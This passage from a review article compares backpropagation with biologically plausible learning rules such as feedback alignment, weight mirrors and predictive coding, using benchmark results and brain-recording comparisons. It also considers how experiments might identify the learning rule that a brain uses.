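On MNIST, the test error was 1.17 per cent for backpropagation, 1.26 for feedback alignment and 1.46 for the best version of target propagation. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 32.41, 37.44 and 39.47 per cent, in the same order. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so guessing gives an error of 99.9 per cent. Backpropagation had an error of 71.43 per cent on ImageNet and feedback alignment 93.08, while every version of target propagation was above 98.

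On CIFAR-10, feedback alignment and target propagation fell behind backpropagation because they gained less from local connections. In fully connected networks, backpropagation and feedback alignment had almost the same error, at 41.32 and 41.97 per cent. Switching to local connections cut backpropagation's error by about 9 percentage points, feedback alignment's by 4.5 and target propagation's by about 3. The smaller gains are a problem for the two alternatives as theories of the brain, since the visual cortex has local connections of roughly this kind.

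Target propagation had particular difficulty with classification. Its feedback function must reconstruct the activity of up to a thousand hidden neurons from ten category scores, and the correct scores are the same for every picture of a dog. The original version avoided this problem by using the gradient to set targets for the last hidden layer. When Bartunov and colleagues removed this use of backpropagation, the CIFAR-10 error rose from 39.47 to about 46 per cent. It fell to about 40 per cent when they added 512 outputs that carried more information about each picture.

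The failure of biologically plausible rules on ImageNet has at least three possible explanations. The existing rules might need changes or better tuning. Researchers might need to find new rules that are consistent with physiology and scale to harder tasks. Or people might do well on such tasks because of other adaptive abilities that the networks lacked.

The experiment could not show which of these readings is right. Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation cannot work on ImageNet, because deeper networks may need more careful tuning and engineers had spent years adapting their designs to backpropagation. Backpropagation also did badly by the standards of the time. Using separate weights for every position takes so much memory that the ImageNet network had to be small, and even a convolutional network trained for comparison had an error of 63.93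 per cent.

### Feedback that follows the forward weights

Later that year, *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested sign-symmetry, a rule that the first study had left out. Under this rule, each feedback connection has the same sign as its forward counterpart, but its size does not depend on the forward weight's size. In the two-weight chain, where w2 is 2, the feedback weight might be 1. An output error of 1 would then lower w1 by 0.1, half as much as under backpropagation but in the right direction. If w2 were −2, the feedback weight would be −1, and the correction would still have the right sign.

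Sign-symmetry was able to learn ImageNet. With ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, its error was 37.91 per cent, compared with 33.14 per cent for backpropagation. With AlexNet, an older convolutional network, its error was slightly lower than backpropagation's, at 47.57 per cent compared with 49.15 per cent. Feedback alignment's error was above 90 per cent in both networks, but using backpropagation in only the last layer of ResNet-18 reduced it from 90.52 to 73.01 per cent.

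Xiao and colleagues suggest that feedback alignment may have done worse in the earlier study because the networks were small and locally connected. That can't be the main explanation, because feedback alignment did almost as badly in their own convolutional networks when it trained every layer.

Sign-symmetry doesn't fully solve the weight transport problem, since the feedback path still needs the sign of every forward weight. Xiao and colleagues propose that growing nerve fibres could follow chemical signals to the right kind of target. The wiring would be simpler under Dale's law, because all of a neuron's outgoing synapses would then have the same sign. The proposal is a reasonable hypothesis about development, but the ImageNet scores do not test it because their networks did not obey that law.

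Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, let the feedback connections learn their own strengths. In one of their two methods, the weight mirror, the network stops processing its input from time to time, and the neurons in one layer fire at random. Their activity passes through the forward weights to the next layer, and each feedback synapse then changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends.

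In the chain, suppose the hidden neuron's random activity is either 1 or −1. The output is then 2 or −2, so the product is always 2, which is the forward weight. If the feedback weight b also decays, it changes by

Δb = η(2) − λb,

where η is the step size and λ the rate of decay. It stops changing when b = 2η/λ, which is 2 if the two rates are equal and otherwise a multiple of 2. In a whole network, the random activities have to be independent of one another, so that the influence of each neuron averages out of its neighbours' products.

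The second method builds on Kolen and Pollack's idea of giving matching connections the same change. They did not explain how a brain could make identical changes at two separate synapses. Akrout and colleagues designed a circuit in which cross-connections deliver the same activity and error signal to both paths, so the change at each synapse can be calculated from signals available there.

The weight mirror and Kolen-Pollack methods came very close to backpropagation on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the error was 23.4 per cent for the weight mirror, 23.9 for Kolen-Pollack and 22.9 for backpropagation. These differences are not much larger than the measurement uncertainty. Sign-symmetry had an error of 33.8 per cent and feedback alignment 98.9.

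Kolen-Pollack and weight mirrors most likely succeeded because they compute almost the same error signals as backpropagation by other means. Akrout and colleagues measured the angle between each method's error signals and those backpropagation would have delivered, where 90 degrees means no relation. The angle fell to nearly zero under Kolen-Pollack and stayed below 25 degrees with weight mirrors, but it stayed above 80 degrees in most layers under feedback alignment.

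*Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) reports that Kolen-Pollack matched backpropagation in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but fell behind in a revised version of ResNet-50 and in networks with 101 and 152 layers. The paper also describes requiring weight changes to match exactly as no less biologically suspect than requiring the weights themselves to match. Kolen-Pollack tolerated some noise in the paper's simulations, but not the mismatched synapses that Gierlich and colleagues later simulated.

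*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) raises a different objection, that both methods need an extra process outside normal inference and learning. The objection is fair for weight mirrors, which would have to operate during sleep or pauses in practice. It applies less well to the Kolen-Pollack circuit, which adjusts its forward and feedback weights at the same time.

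### Where the gap stands

Feedback alignment, which uses fixed random feedback, still performs far worse than backpropagation. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) studied why, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated how many independent directions each rule's weight changes covered over 100 training steps. In the last convolutional layer of a four-layer network, backpropagation's changes covered nearly 100 directions, while feedback alignment's ended up covering about 12. They argue that weights confined to so few directions cannot keep aligning with the feedback.

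Two standard engineering tools helped. Muon, a recent optimiser, evens out an update so that its weaker directions count as much as its stronger ones. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activity using statistics from many examples. Adding random noise to the updates did not help, so the additional directions apparently must come from the error signal.

On ImageNet, the two tools together raised feedback alignment's accuracy with AlexNet from 0.1 per cent, which is chance level, to 20.2 per cent. With ResNet-18, on which training had previously broken down, accuracy reached 27.4 per cent. Backpropagation with the same tools reached 56.6 per cent with AlexNet and 68.2 per cent with ResNet-18.

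Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, improve direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer. A hidden neuron's effect on the output depends on the current activity of the layers above it, which fixed feedback weights can't reflect. The researchers attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer, train it to predict the right answer, and use its derivatives to translate the output error into an error for that layer.

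In a 32-layer residual network divided into four modules, this method classified 85.36 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 72.73 per cent for ordinary direct feedback alignment and 92.23 per cent for backpropagation. Accuracy fell to 81.53 per cent when Lin and colleagues divided the network into 16 modules, which meant that errors had to reach many more layers through the small networks. The method still requires weight transport, though only within the small networks, because the feedback formula runs each small network's own weights in reverse.

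The best recent ImageNet results are much closer to those of backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad cite an accuracy of 68.46 to 69.30 per cent for Product Feedback Alignment with ResNet-18, against 69.69 per cent for backpropagation. Together with the 2019 results, this suggests that rules without weight transport can come within about one percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet in standard networks of up to 50 layers, if the feedback adapts to the forward weights. Even improved versions of fixed random feedback remain roughly 30 to 50 points behind.

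These networks are small by current standards, and nearly all the tests involve classifying images. Nearly matching backpropagation on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a learning rule would work for language or planning, which people also learn.

### What failures and successes imply

A bad score depends on the learning rule, the network and the training choices together. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, feedback alignment had an error of 97.4 per cent in the experiments by Akrout and colleagues, 90.52 per cent in those by Xiao and colleagues, and 72.6 per cent with the improvements that Boeshertz and colleagues introduced. Backpropagation's error in the same three comparisons ranged only from 30.1 to 33.1 per cent. Judging feedback alignment by the first result alone would have considerably underestimated it.

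Feedback alignment also failed on ImageNet when Bartunov and colleagues used networks without shared weights, so convolution alone does not explain the failure. A shared weight has less freedom to align with random feedback because it has to serve every position in the image, and the brain has no such restriction. Feedback alignment has now fallen far short in both kinds of network, in work by several research groups using several training methods.

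This is fairly strong evidence that fixed random feedback is not the cortex's main way of learning hard visual tasks, though it could still play a role in simpler circuits or in combination with something else. The 2018 evidence against target propagation is weaker, because the ImageNet result came from a single network design and the method was very sensitive to its settings.

A good score is weaker evidence about biology. Backpropagation scored best or nearly best in almost all of these comparisons, yet even researchers who favour a backpropagation-like account of the cortex reject the idea that it runs the literal algorithm. Scores are also not enough to choose between rules that perform similarly well. Weight mirrors and the Kolen-Pollack circuit are almost equally accurate, but only weight mirrors would require the brain to have periods of random firing.

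Some successes also depend on steps that no known synapse could carry out. Muon needs information about a whole table of weight changes at once, and Boeshertz and colleagues present it as a way to investigate feedback alignment, not as a model of plasticity. Akrout and colleagues used convolution and batch normalisation, and acknowledge that a more brain-like version would have to replace both. Their result removes the important objection that a network can't learn anything hard without weight transport, but it doesn't show whether the cortex contains such a circuit.

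### Comparing trained networks with brain recordings

Researchers can also test a learning rule without relying on accuracy, by comparing a trained network's internal activity with recordings of brain activity. If the two are alike, perhaps the brain learns in a similar way. An established finding seems to favour backpropagation. In networks trained to recognise objects, the early layers best match V1, the first area of the cortex to process images, and the later layers best match the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area that helps to recognise objects. Most of the leading models on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to neural data, learned by backpropagation.

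That finding is weak evidence about learning rules, because the networks compared seldom used different ones. If nearly all of them learn by backpropagation, the best match will probably be one trained that way. Leutenegger (2026) compared learning rules more directly in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, testing one small convolutional design under five conditions: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and no training.

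The trained networks learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, with five random starting points for each rule. Leutenegger then showed them 720 pictures of objects and compared their responses with functional MRI scans of three people who had seen the same pictures. For each pair of pictures, Leutenegger measured how much the responses differed in the network and in a brain area. The score was the rank correlation between these two sets of differences, so it was high if pictures that evoked similar activity in the network also did so in the brain area.

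In V1, the untrained network scored highest, at 0.053. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity scored 0.027, backpropagation 0.022, predictive coding 0.012 and feedback alignment 0.009. In the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, backpropagation scored 0.008, the other three rules each scored 0.004, and the untrained network scored −0.003. The differences among the trained rules there were too small to be reliable. In IT, no two of the five conditions differed reliably.

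The V1 result is weak evidence that training of any kind makes a network less like the early visual system. All these scores are very low, partly because the brain data are noisy. One person's pattern of differences in V1 had a correlation of only about 0.051 with the average of the other two people's patterns. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that each picture's brightness alone scores 0.054, as much as the untrained network.

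The ranking also depended on how the networks were tested. They had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the test images were 224 pixels wide. When the test images were also 32 pixels wide, backpropagation and the untrained network scored almost the same in V1. After Leutenegger corrected a fault in the evaluation, predictive coding's V1 score fell from 0.039 to 0.012, from above backpropagation's score to below it.

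In November, Leutenegger (2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to how the scans were processed (*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*). A scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture. If this common pattern stays in the data, the measured difference between two pictures depends heavily on how strongly each one activates the whole area. Overall response strength also dominated the differences between pictures in the untrained network, more than in the network trained with backpropagation, and this raised the untrained network's score.

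Removing the common pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the pattern in would create the same false advantage in a second dataset, which had scans of eight people. It did in all eight, with an average lead of 0.116. Under that dataset's standard processing, the untrained network was slightly behind backpropagation in all eight.

Leutenegger also predicted the response of each voxel from a weighted combination of the network's features. With this method, backpropagation beat the untrained network in both datasets, and beat the other three learning rules in the dataset where all of them were tested. This partly restores the older finding. But a simple description of the brightness and contrast in different parts of each picture predicted V1 better than any of the networks. In the second dataset, the typical correlation was 0.417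 for this description, 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network.

V1 is therefore a poor place to look for the effects of a learning rule, at least with networks and data like these. Differences in accuracy also weaken the comparison between rules. The backpropagation network classified 75.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 38.8 per cent for feedback alignment and about 57 per cent for the other two rules. A poor match to the brain may only mean that the network had not learned much. Comparing the rules at equal accuracy would be more informative, although a slower rule might need a larger network or more training to reach it.

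A close match between a network's activity and the brain's would not identify the brain's learning rule either. Activity after training depends on the architecture, the images and the task as well as the rule, and two rules that arrive at similar weights will produce similar activity. The lateral occipital results fit this explanation. Three of the four trained networks reliably matched that area better than the untrained one, so training apparently improved the match, but the data did not indicate which rule had been used.

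## Whether resembling backpropagation counts in a rule's favour

Neither accuracy nor brain recordings have singled out one learning rule, so researchers often judge a rule by how closely its weight changes match those of backpropagation. A close match reassures engineers because the rule should then learn whatever backpropagation learns. Its value for explaining the brain is less obvious, since almost nobody thinks the brain runs backpropagation itself.

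### What every successful rule has in common

The argument for resemblance starts from a fact about small steps. If g is the gradient and Δw is the list of weight changes, the loss changes by approximately

L(w + Δw) − L(w) ≈ g · Δw.

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by that weight's entry in the gradient. Bredenberg and Savin show that a small update lowers the loss only if this sum is negative. In 2023, Blake Richards and Konrad Kording concluded that any rule that reliably improves performance must correlate with the negative gradient, even if the rule doesn't compute a gradient.

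In the two-weight chain, where w1 is 0.5, w2 is 2 and the target is 0, the gradient is 2 for w1 and 0.5 for w2. Hebb's rule raised both weights by 0.05. The inner product of these changes with the gradient is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125, and the loss rose. Feedback alignment with b = 0.3 changed the weights by −0.03 and −0.05. The inner product is then −0.085, and the loss fell.

However, the condition is very weak. An update only has to point less than 90 degrees away from the negative gradient, and half of all possible directions do. For example, if w1 fell by 0.01 and w2 rose by 0.03, the loss would still fall slightly, even though w2 moved the wrong way. A rule that tries a small random change and reverses it whenever performance gets worse will always meet the condition.

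In *Frozen algorithms*, Raman and O'Leary (2021) calculated how closely that kind of trial and error follows the gradient. With N synapses, the cosine of the angle between its updates and the negative gradient averages about √(2/(πN)). For 10,000 synapses this is 0.008, or an angle of about 89.5 degrees. Reward-based rules such as REINFORCE also meet the condition on average, and so does feedback alignment once the forward weights have adapted. A correlation between the brain's rule and the gradient is therefore evidence of little more than that the brain learns.

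Curvature gives a better reason to want a close match. The approximation above treats the loss as a flat slope, but real losses curve, and in a partly trained network a random change usually does harm. Suppose the loss has the same curvature κ in every direction, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the update and the negative gradient. A step of length s then changes the loss by

−c|g|s + ½κs²,

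where |g| is the length of the gradient. The best step length is c|g|/κ, which lowers the loss by c²|g|²/2κ. A rule that points 60 degrees away from the negative gradient makes a quarter of the progress per step that gradient descent makes, and a rule that points 80 degrees away makes only 3 per cent. This may partly explain why weight mirrors, whose error signals stayed much closer to backpropagation's, did far better on ImageNet than feedback alignment.

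A brain might still learn well enough with a rule that matches backpropagation poorly. Raman and O'Leary argue that neurons which seem redundant can compensate for an inaccurate rule, because they make performance more sensitive to useful changes without making it more vulnerable to harmful ones. The extra neurons help most when the rule stays accurate as the circuit grows. They help trial and error less, because it becomes less accurate with every added synapse.

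A closer match doesn't always bring better learning, either. *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* used an automatic search to tune the weights of several local terms in a learning rule. A rule with two terms produced teaching signals closer to backpropagation's than a rule with three, but the three-term rule performed better. Gradient descent also isn't always the best standard. In *Beyond gradients*, Scott and Frank (2024) propose a method that separately controls changes in which inputs a layer's neurons respond to and changes in how they respond as a population. *eLife*'s assessment found solid evidence that the method outperforms online gradient methods when a network learns tasks one after another, the setting where catastrophic forgetting arises.

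There is also more than one gradient to resemble, because the steepest direction depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of weights. If a researcher recorded w1 in units half as large, its value would double and its gradient entry would halve. In the old units, the steepest step would then change w1 by −0.05 instead of −0.2. Both steps lower the loss, and the mathematics does not determine the right units for a synapse. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* describes a real case in which theorists used the same cost function with two different measures of distance, and derived one rule in 2007 and another in 2013 for how a neuron should adjust its own responsiveness.

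All of this assumes that a single loss captures a circuit's purpose. Bredenberg and Savin note that the Hebbian rule in a classic model of memory is useful because it stores stable patterns, not because it directly minimises an objective. They also suggest that the brain may be a collection of systems whose goals only partly overlap, so a change that helps one could harm another.

### When predictive coding gives the same answer

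Several results show that predictive coding can reproduce backpropagation's gradient under certain conditions. Without those conditions, it gives a different gradient. In one example, the chain settled with a hidden error (the activity minus the prediction from the input) of −0.4, but it would have to be −2 to match backpropagation.

One way to get the right signal is to stop after the first settling step. The hidden activity starts at exactly the value that the input predicts, so the only force on it comes from the output error. A step of size γ moves it by

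Δh = γ × w2 × (t − w2·h) = γ × 2 × (0 − 1) = −2γ.

The hidden error is now −2γ, which is backpropagation's signal for w1 scaled by γ. With more settling, the hidden neuron's prediction error starts to pull the neuron back, and the resemblance to backpropagation weakens.

The scaling is a problem because the change to w2 can use the output error of −1 at full size, so the two weight changes are in the right proportion only if γ is 1 or each layer has its own learning rate. With γ = 1, the hidden activity moves to −1.5 and the error is exactly −2, but a second step would move the activity to 6.5. In 2020, Yuhang Song and colleagues used steps of this size to reproduce backpropagation exactly. The error advances one layer per step, so each layer's weights have to change at a specific step. A brain would need a signal to tell each layer when to change its weights, and it would have to ignore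 the neurons' activity after that.

Weak nudging avoids the need for such precise timing. If the output error counts for only a small fraction β in the energy, the network can settle completely and the hidden error is

−2β/(1 + 4β).

Dividing by β gives −0.4 when β is 1, which is ordinary predictive coding, −1.43 when β is 0.1, and −1.92 when β is 0.01. The result approaches −2 as β approaches 0, a limit that equilibrium propagation also relies on. Nudging the output once towards the target and once away from it, then comparing the two results, makes the estimate more accurate. With β = 0.05, this gives −2.08, compared with −1.67 for a single nudge. Al Mubasher and Awad report that this refinement helped reduce equilibrium propagation's test error on CIFAR-10 to 11.7 per cent.

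The signal becomes so small that it would be difficult for a brain to detect. If the hidden activity of 0.5 stands for 20 spikes a second, a nudge with β = 0.01 lowers it to about 19.2. Over a tenth of a second the neuron would fire about twice in either case, so a synapse would have to average over many trials or many neurons to detect the difference. A related condition weakens the feedback at every layer instead of only at the output. The error then shrinks by another factor at each layer it crosses, so synapses in early layers would need much higher learning rates to compensate.

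The most general result requires each layer's prediction of the next to stay fixed at its forward-pass value during settling, even as the activities change. In the chain, the predicted output stays at 1 and the output error at −1, so the hidden neuron keeps moving until its own error balances the feedback. It settles at an activity of −1.5 and an error of −2, which is exactly the error backpropagation requires. In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) extended the equivalence from simple layered networks to any calculation built from differentiable steps. They demonstrated it on convolutional networks and on two kinds of network that process sequences, which performed as well as they did with backpropagation.

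A brain that worked this way would need two versions of the hidden neuron's activity at once. The neuron has moved to −1.5, but the next layer must keep receiving a prediction based on 0.5, and the change to w2 must also use the old value. A separate compartment or cell would have to store the forward-pass activity until settling ended. This problem is very similar to the timing objection to backpropagation, which also requires a record of past activity.

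Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, shows that the two algorithms differ little when predictions are fixed and the step size is 1. Each layer's error then changes only once, from zero to its final value, in order from the output backwards. Removing the redundant operations leaves backpropagation's backward pass. Rosenbaum calls the method "just backpropagation with extra steps" and questions whether it is any more plausible. If the predictions are free to change, as in ordinary predictive coding, letting the network settle for longer does not make its updates match the gradient. On MNIST, the updates came close to the gradient in the last two layers of a five-layer network but differed substantially in the first two. The network's accuracy was still similar to backpropagation's, which is further evidence that learning doesn't need an exact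 match.

*Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) traced the first-step and weak-nudging results, equilibrium propagation and an older method called contrastive Hebbian learning to one mathematical property. The total energy is an internal part plus β times the loss. Before the target appears, the network has settled and the internal part exerts no force. When the target appears, the only force on each neuron is therefore the one that reduces the loss, so at that instant the activities move exactly along backpropagation's gradient. The match lasts only while the activities stay near their starting point. In small networks, the mismatch usually grew roughly in proportion to how far they had moved.

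Predictive coding therefore loses the features that made it attractive when it matches backpropagation. It can account for how cortical feedback alters neurons' activity, but the first-step and weak-nudging results apply only when feedback has barely altered that activity. It also loses its advantage in learning. In the bear example, if the hidden neuron's activity hardly changes or the predictions can't respond, the smell error stays at or near zero and the bear suffers the same interference as it would under backpropagation.

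Matching backpropagation's gradient also gives an engineer with a GPU no advantage, because predictive coding takes longer to compute it. In the 2020 experiments by Millidge and colleagues, predictive coding needed roughly a hundred times as much computation as backpropagation because of settling. Rosenbaum used fewer settling steps and found a smaller slowdown. Training a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 848 seconds with fixed predictions and 20 steps, 300 seconds with a step size of 1, and 58 seconds with backpropagation.

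### Criticism from a contributor

Beren Millidge, who led both the 2020 and the 2022 papers, turned against this line of work in 2023. Millidge argued that the assumptions needed to approximate backpropagation well remove the biological plausibility that was the reason for using predictive coding, and leave an inferior version of backpropagation with much the same problems. The relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation had turned out to be fairly trivial and could be shown in a few lines of mathematics. In Millidge's view, researchers had spent years on variations of it and learned almost nothing about how the brain assigns credit.

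Millidge still considered predictive coding better supported than rival global theories of the brain. Millidge recommended studying the version that settles fully and so differs from backpropagation, particularly in settings where backpropagation is weak, such as learning from one example at a time.

This is a striking judgement from someone with a stake in these results, and it is right about fixed predictions. A circuit that must store its entire forward pass still has the problem that made backpropagation implausible. The criticism is less convincing against weak nudging, where the match is a matter of degree. With β = 0.1, the chain's hidden signal still has the right sign and about 70 per cent of the right size. A brain with moderately weak feedback could learn roughly as backpropagation does without reaching the limit where the match is exact, provided its neurons could carry the smaller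 signals reliably. It would still need feedback connections that matched the forward ones, which none of these results provides.

### Simulations that stop too soon

Fully settled predictive coding is hard to study. In *What most people call Predictive Coding isn't actually Predictive Coding*, Goemaere argues that many of the faster simulations stop long before the activities settle, and therefore test a different algorithm, which Goemaere calls pseudo-PC. Pseudo-PC may learn well, but its results are poor evidence about predictive coding. It is also less biologically plausible, because something outside the network has to halt every neuron at a set time.

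Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, explain why settling takes so long on a computer. An error takes one settling step to reach each new layer, and each step multiplies it by the step size, γ. If the chain had a second hidden neuron below the first, the first signal to reach it would be scaled by γ², or 0.01 if γ is 0.1. Ten layers down, the factor would be one in ten billion, so small that standard computer arithmetic would round the signal away when adding it to an ordinary activity. Larger steps would carry the signal further but make the simulation unstable.

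The lower layers may then not learn at all, and the network's accuracy may not show this. Goemaere and colleagues examined a 128-layer network that other researchers had trained successfully with 128 settling steps. When they ran a training step on a fresh copy, more than 80 layers received no usable signal. About 40 layers did the learning, and the network still worked because its design lets untrained layers pass information along almost unchanged. In ordinary nonlinear networks with 20 layers, proper settling took more than 100,000 steps.

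Goemaere suggests a rough rule that the number of settling steps should be at least the cube of the number of layers. By that standard, the 15-layer network in which prospective configuration beat backpropagation would have needed 3,375 steps, far more than Song and colleagues ever used. This doesn't show that their result is wrong, but Goemaere and colleagues raise the possibility that some of predictive coding's reported advantages were artefacts of poor signal propagation. This doubt applies less to Song and colleagues' experiments on shallow networks.

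The proposed remedy, error-based predictive coding (ePC), adjusts a correction added to each layer's prediction, whereas standard simulations adjust each layer's activity. The computer runs the whole network forward with these corrections and uses backpropagation to find how each one affects the output loss. It then looks for the corrections that minimise half the sum of their squares plus the output loss. *Predictive Coding as backprop with local losses* describes this as a search for small perturbations that improve the network's answer.

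For the two-weight chain, let e be the correction to the hidden neuron. The energy becomes

E = ½e² + ½(0 − 2(0.5 + e))²,

which is lowest at e = −0.4, the same hidden error as before. With a single hidden neuron, ePC and the standard method take identical steps. In deeper networks they take different paths, but Goemaere and colleagues prove that they have the same equilibria. Backpropagation carries the output error to every layer at once, so nothing fades on the way. In a 20-layer linear network, ePC settled more than a hundred times faster.

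It is legitimate to use backpropagation to simulate a supposed alternative to it if the equilibrium is what matters, just as a physicist can calculate where a ball will come to rest without simulating its path. However, ePC is not a model of a brain, and it can't be used to study how activity changes on the way to equilibrium.

ePC came close to backpropagation in accuracy but took longer to train. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it classified 92.17 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 92.36 per cent for backpropagation. An earlier benchmark had reported 53.74 per cent for standard predictive coding, which was unstable in the new experiments. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 68.52 per cent for ePC, 69.94 for backpropagation and 22.83 for the standard method. Training ResNet-18 took 29 minutes with ePC and 6 with backpropagation.

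The settings behind these figures matter more than the scores. In all the convolutional and residual networks, ePC took only five steps of size 0.001. Goemaere and colleagues prove that after one step ePC gives exactly backpropagation's gradient multiplied by the step size, and that it stays close to this if the steps are few and small. In the two-weight chain, five such steps would take the hidden activity only 2.5 per cent of the way to equilibrium. After rescaling, the change to w1 would be within about 1 per cent of backpropagation's. Goemaere and colleagues trained the weights with an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size, which largely cancels the differences in scale.

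The high scores are therefore mostly evidence that something close to backpropagation performs like backpropagation, not that fully settled predictive coding can train a deep network. The paper reports that the experiments "consistently preferred hyperparameter configurations of approximate backpropagation", and that this leaves hardware developers little reason to be interested. These runs also stopped too soon by the standard of Goemaere's own criticism. ePC does provide a practical way to test the settled version, but the preference for barely settling is a discouraging early sign for anyone hoping that this version will beat backpropagation on standard image tasks.

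The slow simulations don't imply that a brain would be slow. Activity in a physical system changes continuously, and a digital computer needs an enormous number of steps to imitate this. For a simplified model of such a system, Goemaere and colleagues derive a formula in which the signal i layers below the output peaks after i time constants. A time constant is roughly how long a neuron takes to respond. If that is 10 to 20 milliseconds, the signal ten layers down would peak after 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Full settling would take longer, which may be too slow for a fast reaction but not for learning from an event that lasts a second or more.

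### The reply from possibility

Defenders of the equivalence results can answer that the results refute the old objection that no local mechanism could do backpropagation's job, and were never meant to show that the brain computes an exact gradient. One counterexample is enough to refute that objection, even if it is clumsy. In 2020, Millidge and colleagues made the modest claim that neural circuits could "in principle" implement standard machine learning algorithms.

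This reply refutes the general claim that local updates can't add up to a gradient. But the fixed-prediction result shows only that a network with local updates can compute the gradient if it also has matched feedback and a stored copy of its forward pass. Nobody has shown that the cortex stores such a copy, so the result leaves open whether the cortex could compute the gradient this way. Feedback alignment performs poorly on hard tasks, but it did more for the biological case because it removed the assumption of matched feedback without adding another.

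Backpropagation can also be a useful comparison for learning in the brain without being biologically plausible. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* used an artificial network trained with gradient descent to model how that area changed in monkeys trained on objects. The study treats gradient descent as a normative tool and accepts that the monkeys' brains may have produced similar changes by other means.

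A close match to backpropagation is good evidence that a rule can learn hard tasks, which behavioural realism requires. It is very weak evidence that a brain uses the rule, because many circuits could produce a similar match and a poor match may be enough for a large brain. The match is useful to an engineer only on hardware where the rule takes fewer resources to run than backpropagation.

The equivalence results are most useful to neuroscience as a source of hypotheses about when the match breaks down. If the cortex works near the limit of weak nudging, a teaching signal should barely change neurons' activity, and learning should cause the kind of interference seen in backpropagation. If neurons settle fully before the synapses change, their activity should first shift substantially toward what they will later produce without the teaching signal. Both versions count as predictive coding,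 and their resemblance to backpropagation gives no reason to expect one in the brain rather than the other.

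## Whether experiments can show which rule a brain uses

Predictions about how activity shifts during learning are useful only if an experiment can tell the rules apart. Infinitely many objectives can have their minimum at the same weights, so even measuring every synapse in a trained brain would not show which of them the brain had been reducing. In the two-weight chain with a target of 1, for example, the squared error, the absolute error and the fourth power of the error are all zero whenever w1 times w2 equals 1. The ambiguity that Bredenberg and Savin found in learning rules therefore extends to trained weights.

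The final weights don't identify the rule either. The chain that ended with w1 at 0.87 and w2 at 1.15 got there by feedback alignment, but backpropagation would reach the same weights from a different starting point. Experimenters therefore have to observe learning while it happens and know beforehand what each rule predicts.

Bredenberg and Savin consider a prediction most useful if it is clearly testable, would refute the theory if false, and separates the theory from as many rivals as possible. Many familiar predictions fail the last condition. For example, nearly every theory that links outcomes to earlier activity assumes an eligibility trace, so finding one would rule out very few theories. Studying the feedback that a circuit receives would distinguish theories better, because they differ in how detailed that feedback needs to be. But when Bredenberg and Savin wrote their review, they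 found no evidence that apical dendrites carry signals about errors or rewards.

### Telling rules apart in simulations

*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learning rules can be told apart even in principle. It used artificial networks, where the true rule is known and every unit can be measured. Two of the four rules tested were versions of backpropagation. These were gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, avoid weight transport, but only information alignment lets the feedback weights learn.

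In one study, researchers trained 1,056 networks. For each learning rule, they used 22 combinations of network design and task, each with 12 combinations of other settings. The tasks included recognising photographs and spoken words. During training, they recorded summary statistics of each layer's weights, its activities, and how strongly its output responded to small changes in its input. They then trained a classifier to identify the learning rule from these records.

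The best classifier hardly ever misidentified a rule, whereas guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. It did almost as well on network designs it had not been trained on. It also easily separated momentum from information alignment even where the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, so it was not just detecting how well each network performed.

Nayebi and colleagues then made the measurements more like those of a real experiment. They found that a few measurements spread widely over training were more informative than the same number taken close together. They also added noise and measured fewer units, in a test where the classifier only had to distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment. Under these conditions, the activities were the most reliable way to tell the two rules apart, while even modest noise made the weights much less useful. This is encouraging for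 neuroscientists, who can record the activity of several hundred neurons far more easily than they can measure the strengths of as many synapses.

The main limitation is that the classifier learned from examples labelled with the correct rule, and nobody has such examples for brains. It also had to choose one of four rules, so it would have assigned one of them even to a brain that used a fifth. None of the four broadcasts a reward or lets neurons settle before the weights change. The classifier did worst when it had to generalise from tasks with labels to a task without them, or from deep networks to shallow ones. A real cortex differs from these networks much more than they differ from one another.

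Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, work out in advance how each rule should change a network's activity, so they don't need labelled examples. This requires knowing how each neuron affects behaviour. With a brain-computer interface, experimenters know this exactly because they choose the formula that converts neural activity into, for example, the movement of a cursor.

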